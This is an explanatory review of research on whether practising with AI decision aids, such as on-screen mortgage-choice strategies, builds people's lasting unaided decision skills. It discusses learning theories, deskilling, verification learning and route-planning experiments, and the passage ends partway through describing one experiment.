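# Does practising with an AI decision aid improve people's unaided decisions?

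## The question and the ideas it rests on

A decision aid helps a person make a decision, either by recommending an option or by describing how to choose. Examples include a program that marks suspicious spots on medical scans and a short list of instructions for comparing loans. Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to build such aids, and people often decide better with one than without. Most evaluations don't test whether people still decide better once the aid is gone.

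Suppose a woman has to choose among three mortgages. Each has one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the 25 years after that, and she sees a rate only if she looks it up. A decision aid advises her to look up the long-term rates first, and to stop when she has seen them all or found the lowest rate possible. She makes ten choices with this advice and does well, then makes an eleventh without it. Does she now choose better than she did before she saw the advice?

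In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) tested almost exactly this aid. People who had it picked the cheapest mortgage far more often than people who did not. But the advice stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment did not test how well people chose after the aid was removed. They noted that participants might simply have followed instructions, or might have made the strategy their own, through repetition or because they understood why it worked. They left it to later research to find out whether practice with an aid builds decision-making competence, the lasting ability to decide well without support.

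### Before, with and after the aid

Researchers cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from unaided performance, which is how well people decide without the aid. They can measure this before people use the aid and after it is removed. Aided performance is how well people decide with the aid. An invented example shows how these scores can differ. A group of people choose mortgages, and their score is the percentage of choices in which they pick the cheapest offer. They first score 45 without the aid, then 80 with it, an aided gain of 35 points. They then choose among new mortgages without the aid. The table gives three scores they might get.

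| Outcome | Unaided before | Aided | Unaided after | Aided gain | Change in unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later gain | 45 | 80 | 65 | +35 | +20 |
| No change | 45 | 80 | 45 | +35 | 0 |
| Later loss | 45 | 80 | 35 | +35 | −10 |

The aided gain is the same in every row, so an observer cannot use it to identify the row. The drop when the aid is removed does not identify it either, because scores fall by 15 points even in the top row, where people have learned a good deal. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this drop the tool-removal cost and warns that, despite its name, it measures what the tool contributes at that moment, not lost skill. Identifying a loss requires the score from before the aid or a comparable group that never had it.

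Experiments have found all of these patterns. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reported that people who had practised cancer diagnosis on 15 cases with full AI help later reached an unaided accuracy of 0.877, against 0.778 for people who had practised without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that players of a disc-based board game held about 27 of 64 discs at the end of a round with AI help, against about 22 for players without it. The players who had been helped showed no reliable advantage in later rounds on their own, though a difference too small to detect may still exist. In the arithmetic and reading tasks of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost the AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Arithmetic is not decision-making, but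 the result shows that AI help can quickly harm unaided performance.

People also learn from practice alone, so the improvement in the top row of the table may not all come from the aid. Suppose a second group chooses ten mortgages with no aid and improves from 45 to 60. The aided group's 65 is then only 5 points higher than practice alone would have given them. If the second group had reached 70 instead, the aided group would have finished 5 points behind, despite improving by 20. Trattner therefore wants the comparison with unaided practice and the comparison with no practice reported separately, since an aid can easily do better than one and worse than the other.

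### Help now and learning later

Educational researchers drew this distinction long before current AI systems. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguish effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology occur while a person and a machine work in partnership, and effects of it are the changes that remain in the person afterwards, which Perkins (1993) describes as spin-offs that occur without the machine. In the invented example, the 35-point aided gain is an effect with the aid, and the change in the unaided score is an effect of it. Salomon and colleagues argue that both depend on how mindfully the person takes part.

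They also ask whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine, and present both views without choosing one. In practice, the answer depends on whether the person will have the tool next time. If a bank shows every customer the same advice at every choice, the effect with the aid may be all that matters. But unaided skill also matters for someone who will choose their next mortgage at a different bank, or who has to notice when the advice is wrong. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, design a test for job candidates that covers both. They mark the work a candidate delivers with an AI assistant, and measure the candidate's own understanding with the assistant switched off. They also note that schools had the same worry about calculators. Research through the 1980s found that pupils who used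 calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their paper-and-pencil skills, except at grade 4.

Psychologists of learning make a related distinction. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use *performance* for the temporary ups and downs seen during or right after practice, and *learning* for relatively permanent changes that support later use. This does not quite match the distinction between effects with an aid and effects of it, because an unaided score taken one minute after the aid is removed is an effect of the aid but still performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's terms.

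The delay before testing matters because the method that looks better at first can prove worse later. In one experiment, people studied short prose passages and then either reread them or tried to recall them. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days and after a week, those who had practised recall remembered more, although they had received no feedback on their attempts.

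Their review also covers physical guidance, which is closer to a decision aid. People practised following a moving target with a joystick, some with another person steering their movements and some without. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched. Following a target with a joystick is very different from a decision such as choosing a mortgage, and people can ignore advice more easily than a hand moving theirs. The study still gives a reason to distrust good performance during practice as a sign of learning.

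Learning can also occur without any improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment, rats that found no food in a maze kept making errors for ten days. Once the experimenters put food there, the rats' errors fell to the level of rats that had found food all along, which suggests they had been learning the maze already. People's impressions of their own learning don't help much either. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students thought that cramming their study into one block worked better than spacing it out, although a century of evidence shows the opposite. So a person's feeling that ten aided choices have taught her a lot is only weak evidence that they have.

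### Nudges, boosts and the test of persistence

A similar question arises in public policy. A nudge steers people's behaviour by changing the setting in which they choose, while leaving every option open. The standard example is a pension plan that enrols employees automatically unless they opt out. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's competence to make their own choices. A boost needs people's attention and cooperation, and they can turn it down, whereas a nudge can work on people who never notice it.

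Boosts can be short-term or long-term. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025), the more recent review, illustrates the difference with a medical example. In a clinic, 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A certain set of symptoms appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. Most people find it hard to work out from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis, but much easier to work it out from counts. Of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those have the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 have the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms have sepsis, or 47%.

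A health authority that prints counts instead of percentages on a leaflet about a test gives readers a short-term boost, because they reason better about that test while they have the leaflet. Teaching people to turn percentages into counts is a long-term boost, because they can use the skill with any statistic they meet. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught this skill with a computer tutorial in 2001, and people's performance had not dropped 15 weeks later.

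Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer a rule for telling nudges from boosts in practice. If behaviour goes back to where it was when a successful intervention is removed and everything else stays the same, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. Herzog and Hertwig, in their review, expect only long-term boosts to persist in this way, which is sensible because a boost such as a leaflet can't be expected to work once the reader no longer has it.

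Becker and colleagues call their method "AI-powered boosting". By these definitions, the mortgage instructions are at least a short-term boost, because they openly describe a way of choosing, people may ignore them, and choices improve while they are on the screen. To count as a long-term boost, they would also have to improve the choice of an eleventh mortgage made without them. Whether an intervention is a boost does not depend on what its designer intended. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff allow that a nudge repeated every day may leave a routine that continues after the nudge stops, in which case the nudge has become a boost. The same could in principle happen with an aid that only recommends an option and explains nothing.

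### What a person would have to carry away

Persistence is an imperfect sign of competence, because habits persist too. The woman with the mortgages may keep looking up long-term rates for years without knowing why. Whether that habit helps her depends on the kind of decision she faces.

She would have picked up a decision strategy, which is a rule for what information to look at, in what order, when to stop and how to choose. "Check the 25-year rates, stop at the lowest possible one, take the mortgage with the lowest" is a complete strategy. It is also an adaptive strategy, meaning one that works well in the situation at hand, since most of the interest on these loans falls in the later years. Someone who will sell the house and repay the loan after twelve months would be comparing the wrong rates by following the same rule. Herzog and Hertwig argue more generally that heuristics, simple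 rules that ignore part of the information, can match or beat more elaborate methods, provided they fit the structure of the environment.

Looking things up also costs time and effort, and a good strategy takes that into account. Becker and colleagues build their aids around resource-rational strategies, those with the best balance between the quality of the decision and the cost of reaching it:

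value of a strategy = expected benefit of the choices it leads to − cost of the time and mental effort it takes

Suppose, with invented figures, that looking up all nine rates saves a borrower £1,000 on average, that looking up only the three long-term rates saves £950, and that each look-up takes effort worth £20. After subtracting the effort, looking up all nine is worth £820 (1,000 − 180) and looking up three is worth £890 (950 − 60). Becker and colleagues argue that people can seldom work out an efficient strategy like the second for themselves, but that many such strategies are easy to carry out once learned. An aid might therefore teach people useful strategies that they can keep using without it.

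Internalisation means coming to use an aid's strategy without being prompted. A test of internalisation has to use new problems, because people may simply remember the answers to old ones. Using what one has learned on a new problem is called transfer, and it is near or far depending on how much the new task resembles the old one. After practice with mortgages, choosing among three new ones with different rates is near transfer. Far transfer would be applying the same far-sighted approach to a choice of degree course, where the important consequences also come late but nothing in the problem resembles an interest rate. Becker and colleagues write that training on simple tasks rarely helps with complicated real-life problems. They present decision aids as a way round this difficulty, since an aid can support the real decision directly.

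Retention is keeping what one has learned after a delay, which for Pan and Bjork (2020) means weeks, months or years. Few experiments with AI wait that long. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes evidence that mostly covers minutes to weeks. It also cautions that when a test immediately follows the removal of help, a drop in performance may reflect lower motivation or adjustment to changed conditions, as well as missing skill. An immediate test can therefore overstate lasting skill if people soon forget the strategy they used, or understate it if the drop is temporary.

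### Aids and tutors

A cognitive tutor is a program that trains people by giving feedback on their own attempts, after which they have to manage alone. A decision aid gives its help before or during the choice, so the person never has to work it out unassisted. Becker and colleagues describe both as ways of conveying the same computer-discovered strategies. The tutor is meant to help people internalise a strategy and then use it independently, while the aid displays a description of the strategy as they decide. Researchers therefore tend to judge tutors by unaided performance and aids by aided performance, which is a large part of why the mortgage question stayed open.

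Some tools work both as a decision aid and as feedback. One interface in Trattner's proposed experiments shows a person the evidence on a factual claim, requires an initial judgement, and only then reveals the AI's verdict and explanation. The verdict helps the person assess the claim, but it also gives feedback on the judgement they have already made. An interface that showed the verdict first could use the same AI and the same words, yet leave the person with far less to do.

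## How using an aid could teach a strategy, or keep people from learning one

The woman who makes ten mortgage choices with on-screen advice might keep looking up long-term rates first because it has worked, or because she has figured out why it works. Or she might follow the advice ten times and learn nothing. Becker and colleagues raised these possibilities but did not test them. Each implies something different about her eleventh choice and her choices months later.

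### Learning from what pays off

People tend to repeat what has worked. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, built a theory on this idea, which they call strategy selection learning. It assumes that a person already has a repertoire of decision strategies, uses each one in proportion to how well she expects it to do, and revises her expectations as results come in. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets out the arithmetic. Each strategy has a strength, and two rules govern how strengths work:

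chance of using a strategy = its strength ÷ the combined strength of all the person's strategies

new strength = old strength + payoff, for the strategy just used

Strategies that the person did not use keep the strength they had.

Suppose the woman knows two strategies, looking up the 25-year rates first and looking up the first-year rates first, and each has a strength of 10. Without an aid, she uses each with a probability of 10/20, or 0.50. An aid then prompts her to look up the 25-year rates first for eight choices, and each choice earns her a payoff of 5, which is added to that strategy's strength. Its strength rises to 50 while the other stays at 10, so once the aid is removed she looks up the 25-year rates first with a probability of 50/60, or 0.83. Most of the change comes early. The probability reaches 0.60 after one payoff and 0.75 after four, and the eighth adds less than two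 percentage points.

These figures depend heavily on the strategies' starting strengths. Rieskamp expresses starting strength as a number of payoffs, and when he fitted the theory to an experiment on picking shares, the average participant began with a total of 18 payoffs across two strategies. With a payoff of 5, each strategy starts at 45 if she has no preference, and eight aided successes raise her chance of using the long-term strategy to only 85/130, or 0.65. Now suppose she has a firm habit, and starts with 15 payoffs for the first-year strategy and 3 for the long-term one. Eight successes raise the long-term strategy to 11 payoffs, which more than doubles her chance of using it, from 0.17 to 0.42, but she is still more likely to use the first-year strategy. She would need twelve successes to make the two equally likely.

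She also has to see how her choice turned out. An experiment can show the result within seconds, but a real borrower learns what her mortgage cost only over decades, and she never finds out exactly what the other two would have cost.

All of this assumes that the payoff strengthens the strategy, but she may credit the aid instead. Suppose she has another strategy, "do what the advice says", which also starts at 10. If she credits all eight payoffs to it, it rises to 50 and looking up long-term rates first stays at 10. Once the advice has gone she can't follow it, so she is back to 10 against 10 and a probability of 0.50. If she splits the credit evenly, the long-term strategy reaches 30 and the probability is 0.75. Her clicks and winnings during the aided choices are the same in every case, so they can't show how she assigned the credit. This example extends the theory, which describes how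 people learn from feedback on their own judgements. Fitting the theory to the aided choices wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because Rieskamp counts a strategy as used whenever the person's choice matches what the strategy predicts, and here both strategies predict the same choice.

In one result from Becker and colleagues, people seem to have learned from reward. In their other task, participants planned a road trip that ended in a city with an airport. One airport hotel always cost $20 a night, and the rest cost at least $260. When people had found the $20 hotel on one trip, about 75% of their early look-ups on the next trip were of final destinations, compared with 23% when they had not. But people who already looked at airports first were the most likely to find that hotel, so the difference may only reflect who was already planning ahead.

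### Learning the value of a look-up

Strategy selection learning describes how people choose among strategies they already have. It does little to explain how someone who has never thought of starting with the last 25 years could learn to do so. Metacognitive reinforcement learning does explain this, by breaking strategies into the mental operations that make them up.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner estimates what each action is worth, acts, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the actual result. In the metacognitive version, the actions are steps in thinking, such as looking up one more rate or deciding to stop. Each step takes time and effort, and some steps lead to a better choice. Suppose the woman expects any look-up to be worth £100. A 25-year rate turns out to be worth £500, a first-year rate turns out to be worth nothing, and she moves her estimates a quarter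 of the way towards these results. She now values looking up a 25-year rate at £200 and a first-year rate at £75, so she is more likely to begin with a 25-year rate next time. Such adjustments can add up to a whole strategy that she never deliberately chose.

He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, describe a strategy as a set of weights on features of the possible operations. The weights shift after every attempt according to how well the operations worked. They suspect that people also supply some of the reward themselves, and may feel pleased when a piece of information improves their plan, before they have acted on it. People differ in how unpleasant they find the effort. Experience teaches them when to stop planning as well as where to look for information. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022)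 found that people came to plan more where planning was worthwhile and less where it was not.

An aid could speed this up. In the task that He and Lieder analyse, fewer than a third of participants were using the best strategy after 120 attempts. Advice on the screen shows people the good operations, so they start collecting evidence about them from the first attempt.

But she learns only about operations she carries out. If she follows the advice every time, she never finds out how badly her old approach would have done, so her estimate of it doesn't change. In Becker and colleagues' mortgage task, she would also have learned little about stopping, because no trial met the condition for stopping early. Look-ups were free, up to a limit of three, so she wouldn't have learned what one more look-up costs. The road trip task charged $10 for each look-up and included a hotel worth ending the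 search for, so it is a better task for learning the whole strategy.

An aid that only names the best mortgage gives her even less to learn from. She looks nothing up herself, so she can't judge from the results which look-ups are useful, and the only step that works for her is asking the aid.

### Understanding the strategy or following orders

Becker and colleagues offer two explanations for why their advice improved decisions. Under the insight hypothesis, people try the recommended strategy because they trust the recommendation to some degree. They then see from good results that the strategy works, and may also understand why. They keep using it because it makes sense to them. Under the compliance hypothesis, people treat the advice as a series of orders, which they may follow without knowing the reason for them.

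In the road trip, hotels along the way cost between $30 and $45, so choosing the wrong one wastes at most $15, while missing the $20 airport hotel wastes at least $240. A person who understands this has a reason to look where the outcomes differ most, and can apply it to other decisions. When choosing a mortgage, she would look up the 25-year rates, or the first-year rate if she plans to repay the loan after twelve months. Someone who has only learned from reward will probably look up the 25-year rates in both cases, at least until a few bad results change her habits.

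The insight hypothesis therefore combines experiencing good results with understanding the reason for them, and a test should separate the two. A person could be convinced by the results and be wrong about why they were good. In the mortgage task, the loan whose rates fell over time was always the cheapest, and it usually had the highest rate in its first year. Someone could have concluded that a high first-year rate is the sign of a good mortgage. That rule would have worked well for the rest of the experiment but badly for choosing a real mortgage.

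Becker and colleagues doubt the most extreme version of the compliance hypothesis, since they presented the instructions as advice for earning a higher bonus, which people were free to ignore. Many did. In the road trip, only about half of the aided group's look-ups agreed with the recommended strategy, which is hard to reconcile with blind obedience. But participants in experiments often try to do what they think the experimenter wants, whatever the instructions say. Becker and colleagues suggest asking people how far they followed the strategy because it seemed expected and how far because they thought it was a good one, then testing whether they understand why it works.

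People may learn a strategy even when they are only complying with an aid. A person who follows an instruction to look up the 25-year rates still looks at them, compares them and gets a result, and under strategy selection learning that result may strengthen the strategy. She would learn nothing only if she credited the aid with the success or paid no attention to what she was doing. Learning may depend on the mental work she does, whatever her reason for doing it.

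### Leaving the work to the aid

Cognitive offloading means leaving mental work to a tool. People do it when they write a shopping list, and they usually lose nothing they care about. According to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), offloading becomes risky when the tool takes over the reasoning, remembering or problem solving through which people acquire a skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly distinguishes uses of AI that replace a person's own mental work from uses that keep her engaged in it, and gives this distinction more weight than whether she uses AI at all.

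What people practise with a decision aid depends on which part of the work it takes over. With Becker and colleagues' instructions, people still click on the rates, compare them and choose, but they no longer decide where to look or when to stop. Those decisions are the strategy itself, so a person may be busy throughout without practising the part she would need to learn. The number of clicks, or other activity on the screen, may therefore be a poor measure of how much she is practising.

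Offloading explains why people might gain less from aided practice than from practice alone, but it does not by itself show that they lose skills they already had. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model how AI might lower or raise human reasoning ability over a lifetime. They conclude that early studies have not established a persistent decline after the help ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* raises the broader concern that developers who build AI to be as helpful as possible in the moment may weaken the abilities of the people it helps.

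Research on movement gives a more specific reason to expect dependence. The guidance hypothesis, proposed by Salmoni and colleagues in 1984, holds that learners who get guidance or feedback on every attempt perform better during practice but worse later without it, because they come to rely on the outside signal and neglect their own. *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, an experiment on tracing curves, describes such learners as failing to develop the ability to detect their own errors. *The Limitations of Being a Copycat* found, as expected, that copying sounds and images helped people at once when they were learning golf putting, but that no benefit remained when they were tested later. The joystick learners whose movements another person steered showed much the same pattern. Advice above every mortgage table would be guidance on every attempt, and the natural remedy would be to show it on only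 some of the tables.

The evidence for the hypothesis is much weaker than its place in textbooks suggests. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant benefit of less frequent feedback, either during practice or afterwards. They also judged the individual studies far too small. A preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, found an advantage for less feedback of 0.06 standard deviations immediately after practice and 0.21 about a day later. The larger advantage at the later test fits the hypothesis, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = .47).

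Individual experiments disagree on whether less frequent feedback helps people learn movements. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, a study of balance, people who received feedback on 67% of attempts improved and those who received it on every attempt did not. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning to coordinate their arm joints remembered the movement better after constant feedback than after feedback on half of their attempts. Most of this research also varies feedback on a movement, whereas a decision aid gives its advice before the choice. The guidance hypothesis is therefore worth testing on decision aids, but it is a poor basis for predicting the result.

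Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain how accountants, auditors and other professionals come to depend on intelligent decision aids. They argued that inexperienced people rely on an aid most, because they have little judgement of their own, and are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. Experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, the aid is familiar and it fits the way they think. Over years of use, the theory predicts, experts lose skill through lack of practice and novices never acquire it. Eventually the profession may stop adding to its knowledge. The theory implies that, among people choosing a mortgage, those with the most to learn from an aid are the most likely to simply defer to it.

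### Checking an aid that is nearly always right

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) tries to quantify how much an aid should teach, which none of these accounts does. The theory, published in October 2026, is a mathematical model with simulations and has not yet been tested empirically. It concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. An AI assistant offers a verdict, the person answers, and an independent source then explains the right answer and the rule behind it.

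One of Trattner's practice claims is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement, because a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. Someone can copy the assistant's correct verdict without checking whether the athletes resemble the people in the claim, and someone who does check may still answer wrongly.

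How often she checks depends on how reliable she believes the assistant to be. Her belief starts from what someone has told her and changes with what she sees:

perceived reliability = (weight × stated reliability + correct verdicts seen) ÷ (weight + all verdicts seen)

The weight is the number of verdicts that the original statement counts for in her estimate. If she gives a weight of 10 to a stated reliability of 0.8 and then sees twenty correct verdicts in a row, her estimate rises to (8 + 20)/(10 + 20) = 28/30, or about 0.93. If four of the twenty had been wrong, as expected at a reliability of 0.8, it would have stayed at 24/30, or 0.80.

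A second equation turns belief into checking:

chance of checking = T + (1 − T) × h

T is 1 when she can't answer correctly without making the check, and 0 when she could simply copy the verdict. h is her own inclination to check, between 0 and 1. It falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and it rises with her confidence in her own judgement. Trattner leaves the form of h open. If, for illustration, h is 1 minus perceived reliability, then when T is 0 her chance of checking starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.07 after the twenty correct verdicts. When T is 1, the chance is 1, whatever she believes. For example, a task could ask which change to the sports-drink evidence would alter the right answer. The answer is a trial run in people who don't exercise, and she can't get that from the verdict "insufficient evidence".

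In Trattner's model, each check strengthens a person's grasp of the rule by one unit. He assumes that reading the explanation without checking adds well under one unit. Her grasp fades with time, more slowly if she spread her checks over several sessions. His boldest assumption is that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it, so a person who checks because she distrusts the assistant learns as much as one who checks because the task forces her to.

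A more reliable aid can therefore teach less, which Trattner calls the accuracy paradox. In his simulations, people checked 16% of claims when they knew the assistant was always right, and 57% when it erred at a stated rate. Over 24 practice claims, that is about 4 checks against 14. If reading an explanation unchecked is worth 0.2 of a unit, an invented figure, the two groups would collect about 8 and 16 units before any fading. The difference in later judgement is much smaller because each further unit adds less. Ninety days after practice, the group with the fallible assistant scored a median of 3.6 percentage points higher without help. Groups whose task required the check outscored those who could copy an always-right assistant by 5.8 points. These numbers come from Trattner's assumptions and chosen parameter values, so they show what the theory implies and are not evidence that people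 learn this way.

He also makes a more surprising prediction, that telling people an assistant sometimes errs should improve their later unaided judgement even if it never errs, because doubt makes them check. The gain in the simulations is 2.4 points. The effect should fade during practice as people see more correct verdicts, and there should be no effect when the task already requires the check. If doubt still helped in that case, it would have to work in some other way, such as by making people think harder about each check or read the explanation more closely. That case is the sharpest test of the theory, but it would take about 2,100 people in each condition to rule out a difference of 1 point, and the simulated advantage would be only 0.9 points even if doubt doubled the value of every check.

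There are good reasons to doubt some of the assumptions. Beginners often learn well from studying worked examples, so reading an explanation without checking it may be worth far more than the small fraction of a unit assumed. The closer its value is to a full unit, the less the assistant's reliability matters. A fallible assistant could also make people warier without making them better at judging claims, so that they reject or withhold judgement on more claims, including well-supported ones. In a simulation of this, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims that deserved acceptance and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other kinds. On a test with few well-supported claims, this could look like learning.

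The theory doesn't apply directly to mortgages, because few decision aids give an independent explanation of the right answer after the user chooses. It applies easily to those that do. If an aid names the cheapest loan and is always right, its user has little reason to look at the rates. Becker and colleagues' instructions require the user to look up the rates to reach an answer, so she can't just copy one. But she can still follow the instructions without asking whether the long-term rates are the ones that matter for her loan, and asking that would teach her when the strategy applies.

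### What each account predicts

Several of these theories say nothing explicit about delays or new tasks. In those cases the table gives what follows from their rules.

| Account | Just after removal | After a delay | On a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy selection learning, credit to the strategy | More use of the strategy than before, unless an old habit is much stronger | No change, since the theory includes no forgetting | Carries over if the person sees the task as similar |
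| Strategy selection learning, credit to the aid | Back to the starting level | Still at the starting level | Nothing carries over except a wish for the aid |
| Metacognitive reinforcement learning | People repeat the look-ups that paid off | No change, since the basic rule includes no forgetting | Carries over where the same kinds of look-up pay |
| Insight | People use the strategy and can explain it | Lasts while they remember the reason | Best chance of far transfer, and people drop the strategy where it doesn't fit |
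| Compliance, with nothing learned | Back to the starting level | Still at the starting level | Nothing carries over |
| Cognitive offloading | Smaller gain than from practice alone, or none | Unknown; a lasting decline is not established | Little carries over where the aid did the reasoning |
| Guidance hypothesis | Worse than after practice with less guidance | The gap persists or widens | No specific prediction |
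| Technology dominance | Novices do little better than before | Experts lose skill over years of use | Novices lack the knowledge to adapt |
| Verification Learning Theory | Gain grows with the number of checks made | Fades, more slowly after spaced checks | Gain on new topics that need a practised rule, none on unpractised rules |

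## Learning decision strategies from practice alone

The benefit of an aid or a tutor is only what it adds to practice alone. Some of the most detailed measurements of what people learn from such practice come from a route-planning computer game that lets researchers see which information people look at and in what order.

### Making planning visible

Mouselab is an older method for studying how people choose among options such as flats. It hides details such as each flat's rent, size and location until the participant clicks on them. Mouselab-MDP extends this to decisions with several steps. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which each action brings a reward and determines what the person can do next.

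*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version of the game. The player guides a spider from the centre of a web. She picks one of three branches, takes a second step along it, then turns left or right, which makes six possible routes. Each location hides a gain or a loss that counts only if the spider goes there. Before moving, she can click on as many locations as she likes to see their amounts, paying $1 per click. Each click stands for thinking about one possible future event.

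In this web, the first step gains or loses $2 or $4, the second $4 or $8 and the third $24 or $48, with the four outcomes at each step equally likely. Someone who moves without clicking earns nothing on average. Someone who opens the three nearest locations and takes the best branch gains about $2.60 on average, less than the $3 the clicks cost. The best strategy is a form of backward planning in which the player opens final locations until one shows $48, then goes there. A player using it makes 3.3 clicks on average and earns about $40 after paying for them.

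Jain and colleagues accept that recording a decision through clicks may change how people make it. Players also see their route's reward immediately after taking it. "Practice alone" in these studies therefore means practice without advice but with immediate feedback, and it may well teach people more than practice outside the laboratory does.

### Inferring a strategy from clicks

Jain and colleagues went through the clicks from one experiment by hand and added a strategy to their list whenever none of the existing ones fitted. The final list had 79 strategies, including not planning at all, opening only the nearest locations, and the backward planning just described. They turned each strategy into a set of probabilities for the next click or for stopping. Under every strategy, some clicks are much more likely than others, but all are possible, to allow for slips.

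A program then searches for the series of strategies that best explains all of a person's clicks. For each trial (one route through one web) it multiplies two numbers:

support for a strategy = chance of using it, given the strategy on the previous trial × chance of the observed clicks under it

Suppose, with invented figures, that people repeat their last strategy with probability 0.61 and switch to each of the other 78 with probability 0.005. A player who has been opening the nearest locations now opens two final ones. If these clicks are 50 times as likely under backward planning as under her old strategy, the old strategy still has more support (0.61 against 0.25). If they are 200 times as likely, backward planning has more (1.0 against 0.61). The program also takes later trials into account, so it tends to treat one odd trial as a slip and a lasting change as a new strategy.

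In tests on simulated players, the program identified the right strategy on 80% of trials and the right type of strategy on 92%. But the simulated players used only strategies on the list. Real people may use others, or change strategy halfway through a trial, which the method assumes they never do.

Jain and colleagues applied it to a control group who solved about 30 of these problems without any feedback on their planning. At first, most of them planned very little or looked only at the nearest locations. Later, the most common approach was to search the final locations for a high value, but the best strategy accounted for only 31% of all trials. About 7% of the group planned very little throughout, and 6% planned well from the start.

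### Adapting to the environment

Backward planning works in that web because the large amounts come last. In *Measuring and modelling how people learn how to plan*, He, Jain and Lieder (2021) tested whether people adapt their strategies to the rewards. They randomly assigned 174 people to three webs with different rewards, 58 to each, and each person played 35 trials. They simulated the strategies participants used, and called the five highest-scoring ones in each web adaptive and five low-scoring ones maladaptive.

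| Possible gain or loss at steps 1, 2 and 3 | What pays | Learned an adaptive strategy | Used a maladaptive strategy on the last trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4; 4 or 8; 24 or 48 | Long-term planning: look at final locations first | 21 of 58 | 11 of 58 |
| 24 or 48; 4 or 8; 2 or 4 | Short-term planning: look at the nearest locations | 16 of 58 | 3 of 58 |
| 5 or 10 at every step | Best-first planning: look nearby, then follow the most promising route | 11 of 58 | 7 of 58 |

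Forty-eight people, or 28% of the total, were counted as learners because they did not use an adaptive strategy at the start but did later. Most of the others were somewhere in between, and some of those may have planned well from the first trial. Adaptive strategies became more common in all three webs, most clearly where the large rewards came last. Of the 11 people who still planned badly in that web, nine had started with a maladaptive strategy and changed it once or never. They seem to have failed because they hardly tried anything else.

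The evidence of learning is weakest in the web where rewards were equal throughout. He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, reanalysed the experiment with a simpler rule that classified each strategy by its first click. Adaptive strategies still became more common in the other two webs, but they became less common in this one. He and Lieder suggest that errors in the original classification may explain the difference. The first click is also a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish someone who opens a nearby location and stops from someone who goes on to search the best route. People also had less reason to change strategy in this web, because all the common strategies that Jain and colleagues found there scored at least 0.74 on a scale where the worst strategy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

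### Learning how much to plan

People also have to learn when planning is worthwhile. In the experiment reported in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, 208 people played 35 trials in one of four conditions. The rewards were either large (−1,000, −100, −50, 50 or 100 points) or small (between −6 and 6), and each click deducted either 5 points or 1.

| Rewards | Cost of a click | Average clicks per trial | Change over the trials |
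|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 5.58 | Rose |
| Large | 1 | 5.69 | Rose |
| Small | 5 | 0.64 | Fell |
| Small | 1 | 2.59 | Fell |

This is broadly what a sensible planner would do. With large rewards, someone who picks a route blindly has about an even chance of hitting at least one loss of 1,000, so planning is worthwhile whether a click takes 1 point or 5. With small rewards, opening one location and avoiding it if it shows a loss raises the expected score by about 2 points, which justifies a 1-point click but not a 5-point one. The researchers excluded 15 people who never clicked on any trial, a reasonable precaution against inattention. But with small rewards and 5-point clicks, never clicking was close to the best policy, so they may have excluded some people who had understood the task at once.

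He and Lieder's reanalysis found that where planning brought little reward, people ended up planning even less than the best strategy required. They infer that people weigh the effort of thinking as well as the fee for each click. A decision aid that teaches a strategy based only on fees and rewards may therefore require more effort than people will keep making without prompting. Across both experiments, 224 of 382 people (59%) changed their strategy at least once or significantly changed how much they planned. The rest include people who failed to learn and probably some who had little left to learn.

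### Discovering a strategy that nobody starts with

Looking ahead to the final outcome is a familiar idea, so people in these experiments may only have needed to learn when to use it. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, by He and Lieder, used a web designed to call for a strategy people were unlikely to know. Exactly one branch began with a gain, and one of its two final locations always held +50 and the other −50. People lost 1 point for opening one of the nearest locations, 3 for a middle one and 30 for a final one.

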